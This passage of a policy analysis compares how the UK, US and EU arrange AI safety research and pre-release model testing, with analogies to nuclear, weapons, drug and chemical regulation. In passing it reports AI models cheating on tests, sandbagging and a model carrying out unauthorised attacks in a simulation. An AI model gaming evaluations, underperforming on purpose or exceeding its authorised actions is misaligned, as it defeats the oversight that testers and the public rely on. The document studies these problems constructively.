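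The committee wanted agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management, and to write guidelines for such choices before considering a particular chemical. But it advised against moving risk assessment to a separate institution. Assessors need to know which decisions their work will inform, and regulators need help interpreting uncertain estimates. Separation could cause delays and lead assessors to answer questions that regulators weren't asking. It also would not fix the main problem, a lack of scientific knowledge.

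The EPA's Office of Research and Development followed part of this advice. Its scientists assessed the hazards of many chemicals, and other EPA offices used the results to write rules. This gave the scientists some distance from the decisions, but their assessments could be very slow. The office published a draft assessment of formaldehyde in 2010, a National Research Council committee heavily criticized it in 2011, and the office did not finish it until 2024. People continued to breathe formaldehyde in the meantime, which illustrates the tension between careful assessment and timely protection in what Jasanoff called regulatory science.

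In July 2025 the EPA announced that it would eliminate its research office, which had about 1,500 staff. It planned to create a smaller science office under its administrator and move some scientists to the offices that write rules. Earlier that year, it had said it would add more than 130 experts to its chemicals office, which had over 500 overdue reviews of new chemicals.

More reviewers should help clear that backlog, and closer contact between scientists and regulators is consistent with the 1983 advice. The greater danger is to research that no regulator urgently needs. An office with 500 overdue reviews is unlikely to spend five years developing a better way to test chemicals, even if it would make the next 5,000 reviews faster and more accurate.

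### The four arrangements compared

| | Nuclear power | Weapons | Medicines | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | Department of Energy and the regulator's research office | Military laboratories, universities and companies | Universities, public institutes, companies and FDA laboratories | Universities, government laboratories and, until the 2025 reorganisation, a large EPA research office |
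| Evidence on the product | The company that wants a licence | The services' test agencies, using plans the Director approves | The drug company | The manufacturer, with EPA estimates where data are missing |
| Decision | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Pentagon, after the Director reports | FDA | EPA |
| Reason for the arrangement | The old commission promoted the reactors it licensed | The services bought weapons that had tested badly | Unsafe drugs had reached patients | Assessors and regulators need to work closely without confusing their jobs |
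| What went right | One experiment could check many companies' calculations | Realistic tests exposed faults that technical tests had missed | The regulator sees detailed data and can refuse approval | Scientists had some distance from the decisions |
| What went wrong | Research neglected small faults before Three Mile Island | The Pentagon can ignore the findings, and cut the testers' staff | Some harms appear only after approval | Some assessments took many years |

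In all four fields, the government has had some expertise of its own, even where companies produce most of the evidence. Congress separated the agencies' work of promoting nuclear power from regulating it, and buying weapons from judging their tests. But it did not require researchers to be completely separate from the people who assess products. The main conflict of interest was usually between those who wanted a product to succeed and those who had to judge it.

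### Where the comparison with AI fails

The first difference is that AI has no settled test methods. The FDA and a drug company may argue about a trial, but they agree on what a randomised trial is and why it is useful. AI evaluators are still discovering how much basic choices, such as the token budget, can change their results. An official with the Director's power to reject inadequate test plans would often have no accepted standard for judging them. AI testing is more like nuclear licensing during the dispute over emergency cooling, when regulators had to make decisions while the method was in doubt. Confirmatory research is therefore more important for AI than for a mature technology.

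AI products also change much faster. The Javelin's 50 design changes took about three years, while UK AISI had a stronger version of Claude Mythos Preview to test within weeks. A drug is usually the same chemical for as long as it is on sale. Other regulators have rules for smaller changes. A drug company that moves production to a new factory normally has to show that the product is equivalent, but doesn't have to repeat all its trials. American nuclear plants can make many changes without approval if they meet set criteria. Such rules work because engineers and chemists usually know which changes matter. Nobody can yet reliably tell which changes matter for AI, where even a different harness can greatly change a model's score.

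Most countries also have no power to license AI models. A drug company has to give the FDA its data before it can sell a drug, even if the FDA reviewed its last one badly. An AI developer in Britain or the United States can respond to a bad review by refusing to work with the evaluator next time. Outside assessors of AI, which some have proposed, would face the same difficulty unless a law gave them access. The Pentagon's test office doesn't need a licensing power because the government is the customer and can refuse to buy a weapon. Governments could use the same leverage over AI systems they buy, but it would be much weaker over models sold to the public.

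Few people know how to test frontier models well, and many of them work for the developers. The 1974 Act called for "adequacy of technical and other resources" on both sides of the split, and Congress could transfer experienced staff from the old commission to the new regulator. An AI institute has far fewer people to divide. The recent cuts at the Pentagon's test office suggest that a tester can keep all its legal powers and still become much less effective, because someone who knows little about a weapon may approve a test plan without noticing what is missing.

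## How have governments arranged research and release testing for AI?

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a survey by Araujo, Fort and Guest, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three were technical bodies inside government, worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Evaluations were central to their work, which also included research, standards and cooperation with others.

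By December 2026, governments' arrangements had diverged. Britain still has one institute that does research and tests models before release. The United States has divided the work among several agencies and keeps much of it secret. The European Union relies on a regulator that can fine developers and make them withdraw a model.

### Britain's single institute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and calls itself a research organisation. No statute defines its remit, so ministers can change that remit without a vote in Parliament. They did so in February 2025, when they renamed the institute, removed bias and freedom of speech from its remit, and added a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office.

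The institute has reported funding of £66 million a year and a technical staff of over 100. It also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which opened in 2025 with £15 million to support work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The project's backers include Anthropic and, since early 2026, OpenAI, so the institute helps distribute research money from two companies whose models it tests. Another programme has offered grants of up to £200,000 for studies of AI's risks to society as a whole.

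The institute's own staff also do research, including the studies of token budgets, cheating and sandbagging. This research does not have to be finished before a model launches, but much of it needs models that only developers can supply. Release testing depends even more on developers' willingness to cooperate.

Most of the institute's teams specialise in a risk, such as cyber attacks or dangerous biology, and do both research and release testing. For example, the institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network that it can use to test any model. Testing GPT-6 Astra on it produced evidence about that model, and comparing Astra with older models produced a finding about progress. The institute's headline budget doesn't divide the £66 million between research and release testing, and anyone trying to do so would have to decide how to count those five months.

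The institute also chooses what to publish, but it has no power over model releases. It puts some findings in quick public reports, such as the one on Claude Mythos Preview, and shares others only with developers and government agencies.

### The American testing agreements

In early May 2026 the American arrangement still resembled a small version of the British one. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from August 2024. NIST then announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said CAISI had renegotiated the old ones to reflect the administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

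By then, CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. The total seems to include tests done before and after release, so it doesn't show how many could have influenced a launch.

CAISI depended on these agreements for access because no law required developers to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

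The centre's job also included research. In slides from March, NIST (2026) lists tasks from the government's AI Action Plan, including supporting the science of measuring AI, maintaining evaluations related to national security, and helping federal agencies evaluate systems for themselves. Another task is to study Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, publish the results. This is a lot of work for a centre with a budget of $10 million. If an expert costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the budget would cover about 33 people, with nothing left for computing.

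### What Executive Order 14409 changed

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), President Trump's order of 2 June, makes the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for designing both the classified cyber benchmarks and the voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. The NSA's director designates which models are "covered frontier models". The three agencies consult NIST's director and other officials on the design, but the order does not name NIST's director among the officials to consult on each designation.

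Under the order, the government's 30 days with a model come before the model's release to "trusted partners", though some press reports place them just before its public release. If those partners get the model a month before the public does, the government's review could start two months before the public release. The developer might still be changing the model or its safeguards then, and the Mythos tests showed how much a few weeks can matter.

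The order covers only cyber abilities, not biological or chemical risks, and provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the resources for developing the benchmarks are unclear, and that the voluntary scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declines to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Congress could make testing compulsory, and at least one bill would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

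### The halt to public reports

The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The story, carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cites unnamed "people familiar with the matter". They also said that the White House had told CAISI to take down its May announcement and that CAISI was still evaluating models internally. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross.

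The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), dated 8 November, states that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its public reports on models had suddenly ended. This leaves little doubt that the reports stopped, but the account of who stopped them, and why, still depends on the Journal's anonymous sources.

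The reasons for secrecy are weaker for some CAISI reports than for others. In September 2025, for example, CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. Anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models, so withholding a similar report today would hide little from an attacker and would mainly deprive other evaluators of scores to compare with their own.

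### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Axios that it was ready by the deadline, but the administration has not published it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. The official responded that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

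Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed sources familiar with the White House's 4 August meetings with companies. According to them, a covered model has closed weights, state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but the last two are not clearly defined. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that officials from several offices will take part in each review, that the models will stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and that the administration encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible. That request makes sense for a release decision, but it may conflict with reviewing models early, before trusted partners get access.

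The framework reportedly excludes open models. The best of these are only months behind closed models in hacking, so an ability that the NSA reviews in a closed model could soon appear in an open one without review under the framework. Reviewing the closed model would still give defenders some warning.

Accounts of the August meeting differ on whether the companies accepted the plan. Fortune (2026) reported that those who attended agreed to it, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements. Both may be right, since companies can agree privately. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that three weeks later a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but that the agency's deputy director did not say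 which companies were taking part.

### Control of releases through export law

The order expressly rules out licensing, but the government soon used another law to restrict two models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Under American export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

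The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" by the department's export control bureau. Diversion is when technology reaches someone who is not supposed to have it. Capability tests can show how much harm that person could do with a model, but assessing diversion also requires evidence about who can access the model and how well the developer protects it.

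The government kept some influence when it lifted the controls. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report them and work with the government on how to release future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

DW reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds that the government worked closely with the company before the model's debut on 9 July.

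These cases give reason to doubt that the framework is fully voluntary. A developer may legally refuse to join, but it knows that the government has already made a competitor cut off foreign users and, in effect, everyone else. Export controls are a crude way to act on a test result, though, because restricting who may use a model does little to stop an American criminal from misusing it.

### What NIST still does in public

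NIST has continued to publish methods. On 27 July, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, a platform for testing models on data that their developers have never seen. A separate NIST unit, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs it. In the first three tasks, models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Developers can volunteer their models and compare them with others on the same data.

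The platform also accepts data from organisations that want to know how well the leading models do a particular task. For example, a public laboratory that wants to use AI to sort microscope images could submit a private set of its own images and receive careful measurements of several models. These measurements would be better evidence for its deployment decision than a frontier model's score on hacking tasks, though the laboratory would still have to find out how its staff use the results.

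In August NIST published a draft guide to help organisations design their own evaluations in four stages (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). CAISSI followed in November with a draft on uplift studies, open for comment until 22 February. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft two weeks after the Associated Press reported that the centre no longer published its research. The centre evidently still publishes some work, but it no longer reports publicly on particular models.

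This division differs from the one between research and deployment-specific evidence. Published methods help other evaluators, but a general finding, such as the trend UK AISI found in AI models' hacking ability, also requires years of test scores. American evaluators with clearance may be able to identify such trends from classified results, but outside researchers can't check their work or add to it.

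### A new name and a vacant post

The "SI" in CAISSI comes from a late September executive order that directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one. CAISSI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the new name does not by itself change what the center tests.

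The leadership changes probably matter more. In April a former Anthropic researcher led the centre for a few days before the White House forced him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The centre still had no permanent head in November.

The Associated Press also reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Even if the account is accurate, it does not show that anyone has altered a finding. Some people fear that this could happen, while others hope that closer contact with the White House will bring the centre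 more attention and money.

The public record supports these claims to very different degrees:

| Subject | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | NIST announced them in May | The White House told CAISI to remove the announcement |
| Cyber benchmarks | The order makes them classified and lets the NSA's director designate models | Some officials thought this duplicated CAISI's work |
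| Reports on models | Congress asked in August why they had stopped | Cairncross and others ordered the halt |
| August framework | The order lists what it should cover | It excludes open models and has no clear definition of a covered model |
| Reporting line | The centre is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department | Staff also report informally to the White House |

Cairncross has left his post, and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton became acting national cyber director in November, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton also chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group with 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. Its recommendations could change the arrangement again in early 2027.

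Meanwhile, the administration has asked developers to arrange their own checks. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord in September agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board review of their compliance by 31 January. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials set these dates with the companies on 3 December. The auditors may produce useful evidence about particular models, but the companies will choose and pay them.

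### A regulator in Brussels

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test their models, including by attacking them, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. As with medicines, the developer must produce most of the evidence about its own product.

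The European Commission's AI Office supervises these duties, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The office can first ask the developer for documents. If the documents do not show whether the developer is obeying the law, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

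A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help, including tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks.

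Using contractors gives the AI Office access to specialists it might struggle to hire, but the office still needs enough expertise to choose good contractors and notice bad work. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technical experts. The regulator is also not completely separate from the researchers, since the AI Office has taken part in the international joint tests.

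The EU has much stronger powers than Britain, but it does not approve models before release. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice promise to give its AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time they release it. The office can act if it finds a problem later, but people may already be using the model by then. UK AISI can sometimes find problems before release, but it has to persuade the developer to fix them.

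By December 2026, the Commission had held its powers for four months. That is too little time to tell whether its evaluations could withstand a legal challenge, or how much of them it will publish.

### France and Singapore

France set up its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. The institute brings together four existing organisations, including the national computer science institute, the cybersecurity agency and the national testing laboratory. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat leads it with officials from the economy ministry. This arrangement lets researchers and product testers work together while keeping separate employers and budgets, but every large project needs several organisations to agree on priorities.

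Singapore placed its AI Safety Institute in a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, although the government funds it and works closely with it. A separate government-backed foundation gathered evidence about particular uses of AI through a pilot that matched 17 organisations deploying AI systems with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations had real products to test, such as a hospital's tool for summarising records, and the testing firms learned which methods worked in practice. This arrangement did not require the university to become the official tester of every product or the government to hire all the testers.

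### What these cases can show about separation

The three largest arrangements differ in almost every respect:

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | Agreements with developers and an executive order | AI Act |
| Research | UK AISI and the researchers it funds | NIST, including CAISSI | Mostly outside experts and contractors |
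| Tests of particular models | UK AISI | CAISSI, with classified cyber benchmarks from the Treasury, NSA and CISA | Developers, with evaluations by the AI Office where needed |
| Money and staff | £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff | $10 million a year for CAISSI, which has no permanent head | About €9 million for outside help and over 125 staff for all the office's work |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory, with fines for refusal |
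| Publication | Methods and selected results | Methods, but currently no reports on models | Too early to tell |
| Power over release | None | None under the order, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

Britain has shown that one institute can do research, test unreleased models and publish some of the results within days. Nobody knows whether two British institutes with the same money and staff would have done better.

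The United States has come closer to separating the two roles. NIST publishes methods, while the NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to be covered. The order dealt only with cyber abilities, but the reported halt applied to all of CAISI's model assessments, so secrecy covered more work than the government transferred to security agencies. Officials chose separation and secrecy at about the same time, but neither required the other. The government could have moved the cyber tests and kept publishing on other risks, or left everything with CAISI and classified it.

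This makes the results of the American change very hard to interpret. If the government misses a dangerous ability in a new model in 2027, the cause might be poor communication between agencies, but it might also be CAISSI's small budget, the loss of experienced people or the lack of outside criticism. If the government instead catches every danger, the cause might be the NSA's knowledge of hacking or the pressure on developers to cooperate after June. A comparison with Britain would not identify the cause, since UK AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISSI and the British government has kept publishing.

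Comparing cyber and biological testing within the United States would be more informative. The order gave security agencies the lead on cyber benchmarks but created no such process for biological risks. Both kinds of testing have had the same leadership changes and the same halt to public reports. If the quality of cyber testing changed much more than that of biological testing, the new division of work would be a more likely cause, although the NSA's expertise and the classified benchmarks could also explain the difference.

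Making this comparison would require access to both sets of results. The Government Accountability Office did something similar for weapons testing in 1997. Its auditors can work with classified material, so Congress could ask them to compare the tests without making the results public. The auditors would need to know which version of each model the government tested, what the testers missed and whether the developer received the findings before launching the model.

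## Should one institute do both?

When Britain gave one institute both jobs, "there was no playbook for what an AI Safety Institute should be", as UK AISI recalled a year later. Arguments about the design often mix three questions that a government can answer separately: whether researchers and testers should share an employer, whether the people who set a standard should also apply it, and whether testers should control a system's release.

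### The case for combining the roles

Tests of frontier models go out of date quickly, so testers have to keep inventing new ones. UK AISI expected no model released in 2026 to pass the Zero Energy test, but at least one did. Tests also become less useful as they spread. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with the American centre. Scale's Max Fenkell said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so governments need questions the models have never seen.

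Passing work between two institutes would add delays that could take up much of the time a test is useful. Suppose researchers start building a test whose hardest task is four times as long as the best model can manage. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, models will be able to do that task in 9.4 months. A test that takes five months to build would then be useful for 4.4 months. If agreeing the specification with a separate testing agency adds three months, that falls to 1.4 months.

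This is a good reason to keep test development close to testing, although Scale's role suggests that a company can do some of the development. It is a weaker reason to add long studies, such as the laboratory trial with novices, because they would rarely finish in time to shape the next test.

Another argument for doing both is that scarce experts join for the research. UK AISI had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by that May, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It has since reported a technical staff of over 100. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government on lower salaries than companies pay. Interesting research probably helps with recruitment, but working with unreleased models might too, and it's hard to tell which matters more.

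Two institutes could also share staff through joint posts, like those of FDA scientists who split their time between research and reviewing applications. Another option is a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), a private organisation that works for a government agency under a long-term agreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Commerce Department, partly because such centres combine "the flexibility of private organizations" with a public mission. So research may attract good staff, but those staff don't have to work in the same institute as the testers.

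An institute that gains access to models for testing can also learn which questions need study. UK AISI examined its own tests and learned how often models cheat. A research-only institute could still have studied cheating, but it might not have known how common it was in the newest models.

The disadvantage is that an institute can lose access for both purposes at once. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites a letter from that month in which the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model. Asked whether the restored access would last, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said Britain had to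 be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Having both roles made the institute less vulnerable in one way, because its researchers could keep studying open-weight models and old test records during those 17 days. An institute that only tested unreleased models would have had much less to do.

Finally, a team that does both can judge how far to trust a result. In a November letter to the Prime Minister, UK AISI wrote of current safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Making that judgement requires knowing how safeguards fail in today's tests and how well such findings have held up as models improved.

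A separate testing agency could get much of this knowledge from research reports, if the reports included error rates. But reports leave things out, and a tester who gets a strange result two weeks before a launch would rather ask the person who designed the method. The benefit of a single institute is real but fairly small, and two institutes on good terms could get most of it by phone.

### The case against, and some replies

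An institute that wants developers' models for its research has a reason to go easy on those developers. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), summarises this criticism and describes the first institutes' relationship with industry as "productively close" but possibly harmful to their impartiality. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, says this is hard to avoid because the institutes need good relations to get access. UK AISI says on its website that it has a growing research partnership with Google DeepMind. It also tests Google's models.

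UK AISI's published findings aren't obviously soft. It reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, named the developer, and went on to test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its letter to the Prime Minister was also blunt, but it criticised the whole industry's techniques, which is less likely to offend any one company. Neither example is strong evidence that the institute doesn't soften its findings, because it would probably do so by leaving results out, which outsiders would not see.

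Splitting the institute would not solve this problem, since a body that only ran tests would still need developers' goodwill, though it would have less to lose if a developer took offence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI testing with car safety, where one American agency crashes cars, analyses and publishes the results, and sets national standards. That agency can do all of these jobs without carmakers' goodwill because it can buy cars from dealers. An AI institute can't buy an unreleased model, so a legal right of access would protect its findings better than a split.

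Requiring the institute to publish every case in which a developer declines to provide a model before release would also help. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that no British rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public about these refusals. If they were published, a developer would find it harder to punish a bad review by quietly withholding a later model.

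Critics also worry that release deadlines will crowd out long studies. Suppose each release test takes ten specialists three weeks. Twenty releases a year would need 600 person-weeks, or only about 14% of what 100 staff work in a year at 44 weeks each. But if four developers launch in the same month, the institute could need 40 specialists at once. If it has only 40 people with the right skills, all other work in that subject stops for three weeks. A laboratory study can't be paused that long because its cells would die.

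UK AISI's other duties are also growing. In October the government asked it to help develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A month later, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The Prime Minister also offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

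Two institutes might protect research better in busy months, but each would need enough specialists for its own busiest month, and few are available to hire. A single institute can instead limit how many researchers its testing teams may borrow. This works only if the director is willing to leave some models untested when the limit is reached.

An institute full of ambitious researchers might also neglect routine tests in favor of new research. Researchers build their reputations on new findings, and running the same test on a twentieth model is unlikely to add to them. The institute can reduce this problem by promoting people for careful testing and by making clear that routine results can become research, as they did in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

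People who design a test are also poor judges of its faults. OpenAI found the faults in its own SWE-bench Verified, but only after developers had relied on the scores for a long time. Having a separate testing agency run the same questions would not have removed the faults. Somebody who did not design the test has to check it, and that person could work for the same institute as long as the designer has no influence over their career.

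The last objection is that giving an institute control over decisions can lead to political control over its research. If the institute could block a release, a minister who wanted the investment might put pressure on the researchers who define what counts as a dangerous ability. The research might then become less reliable for everyone else who uses it.

British ministers have changed UK AISI's work even though the institute has no power to block anything. Ten days after announcing the institute's new name, Kyle (2025), then the responsible minister, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee to explain its focus on security. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute interpreted UK AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards defence and national security. In September 2026, Jade Leung became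 both vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her second post may help ministers understand the evidence, but it also makes it harder to tell the institute's advice from the government's policy.

Taking decisions away from researchers would therefore not keep politics out of their work. A law fixing the institute's remit and the director's term would make interference harder but not impossible. The Pentagon's test office, for example, lost most of its staff while keeping its legal independence. Being close to political leaders can also help an institute, and some people hope it will help the American centre.

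### What critics and defenders propose

After UK AISI's first six months, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded in *Safety first?* (2024) that AISI's approach was "so far failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute had interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluations. It argued that developers can train models to pass the tests and can change a model after a government has tested it, and that nobody can establish a system's safety without studying how people use it.

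The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted UK AISI to develop tests with sector regulators. It also wanted laws giving UK AISI access to models and their training data, and the power to block dangerous releases. It argued that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

Later evidence supports the point about changes after testing. UK AISI's first report on Claude Mythos Preview apparently covered a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners were using. But the claim that testing is meaningful only if the tester can block a release is too strong. Developers have fixed weaknesses that UK AISI found, and owners of British networks can act on a warning whether or not a model goes on sale.

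The government answers that it never promised assurance. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the minister's reply that it was committed to scientific research and that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems where people use them. The reply is consistent, but it does not resolve the Ada Lovelace Institute's main complaint, because in Britain the developer still decides whether a frontier model is safe enough to release.

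The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan would combine more functions within UK AISI, although people sometimes cite the organisation in arguments for splitting AISI up. Under the plan, AISI would do research, develop tests with regulators and gain the power to stop a release. Internal safeguards would then be much more important, since a researcher's choice of threshold could stop a company from releasing a product.

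The Federation of American Scientists has a different objection, which concerns Executive Order 14409. In October 2026 its contributor Mingyan Liu wrote that giving one official the roles of standard-setter and verifier "creates a concentration of authority with no outside validation". Liu proposed that the Defense Department choose qualified federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. Federal agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision. Liu accepted that this would take more time and money, but thought it manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

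FFRDCs have little reason to please AI developers, who don't fund them, but they do depend on the agencies that sponsor them. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would also choose the assessors. One of the centres Liu names is part of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had to stop its work for the Pentagon's test office after the 2025 cuts. The assessors would be more independent if another department sponsored them, and the Federation's proposed laboratory at Commerce could fill that role.

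Others put more weight on openness. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that the order gives the Government Accountability Office no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. An outside assessor with clearance could find a mistake in the benchmarks, but the public would never hear about it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple threshold so developers know whether their models will face review.

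In IAPS's collection of reactions, Brianna Rosen praised the order's classified benchmarks and closer cooperation with industry as "important steps toward a more systematic approach". Her view is compatible with Liu's, since a systematic process run by one agency can still contain mistakes that nobody outside the agency could catch.

Defenders of Britain's combined model usually argue that the state needs its own expertise. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that governments have a key role in "providing publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems", and it also assigned the new institute fundamental research. UK AISI presents evaluation and research as one job on its website, where it says it aims to "understand the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI" and to develop and test ways of reducing the risks.

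Developers have also spoken in favour of government testing. OpenAI asked American policymakers to give the centre at NIST more money and support, according to ABC News. Lawfare reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman thought Executive Order 14409 "gets the balance right" and that Anthropic called it an important step. None of these statements is about whether researchers and testers should share an institute. Developers also have an interest in supporting voluntary testing, because the likely alternative is a regulator that can refuse permission.

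### Three possible designs

A government could keep one institute but separate its staff into three teams. One would do research, another would test models before release, and the third would review the tests and sign off the reports. The reviewers would need their own head, who could publish a disagreement without the director's permission. This design would be quick and make the best use of scarce experts. Its weakness is that all three teams would share a director, a budget and a need for developers' goodwill.

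In another design, a research institute advises a separate body that makes the decision. Britain already has part of this. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* quotes a minister telling the House of Lords that the institute's research is "advice the Government listen to". The institute's findings would be more credible because it would gain nothing from either decision. Outsiders could also compare its advice with what the decision-maker did.

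However, the decision-maker would need to understand the advice. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that many British regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise in AI. A regulator without experts would either follow the evaluation institute's advice every time, which would make the separation a formality, or overrule it for bad reasons. If regulators hired enough experts to avoid this, the evaluation institute could have too few.

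A third design would use accredited private assessors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set the requirements and that the UK Accreditation Service certify firms that meet them. This would take the institute beyond its present remit, so ministers would have to agree. They have already said they want a larger assurance industry alongside the institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

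The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes two kinds of assessment. A confirmatory assessment checks how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions follow from the results, while a robustness assessment uses independent methods. The confirmatory kind is cheaper and quicker, but it could miss a danger that the developer's tests were not designed to find.

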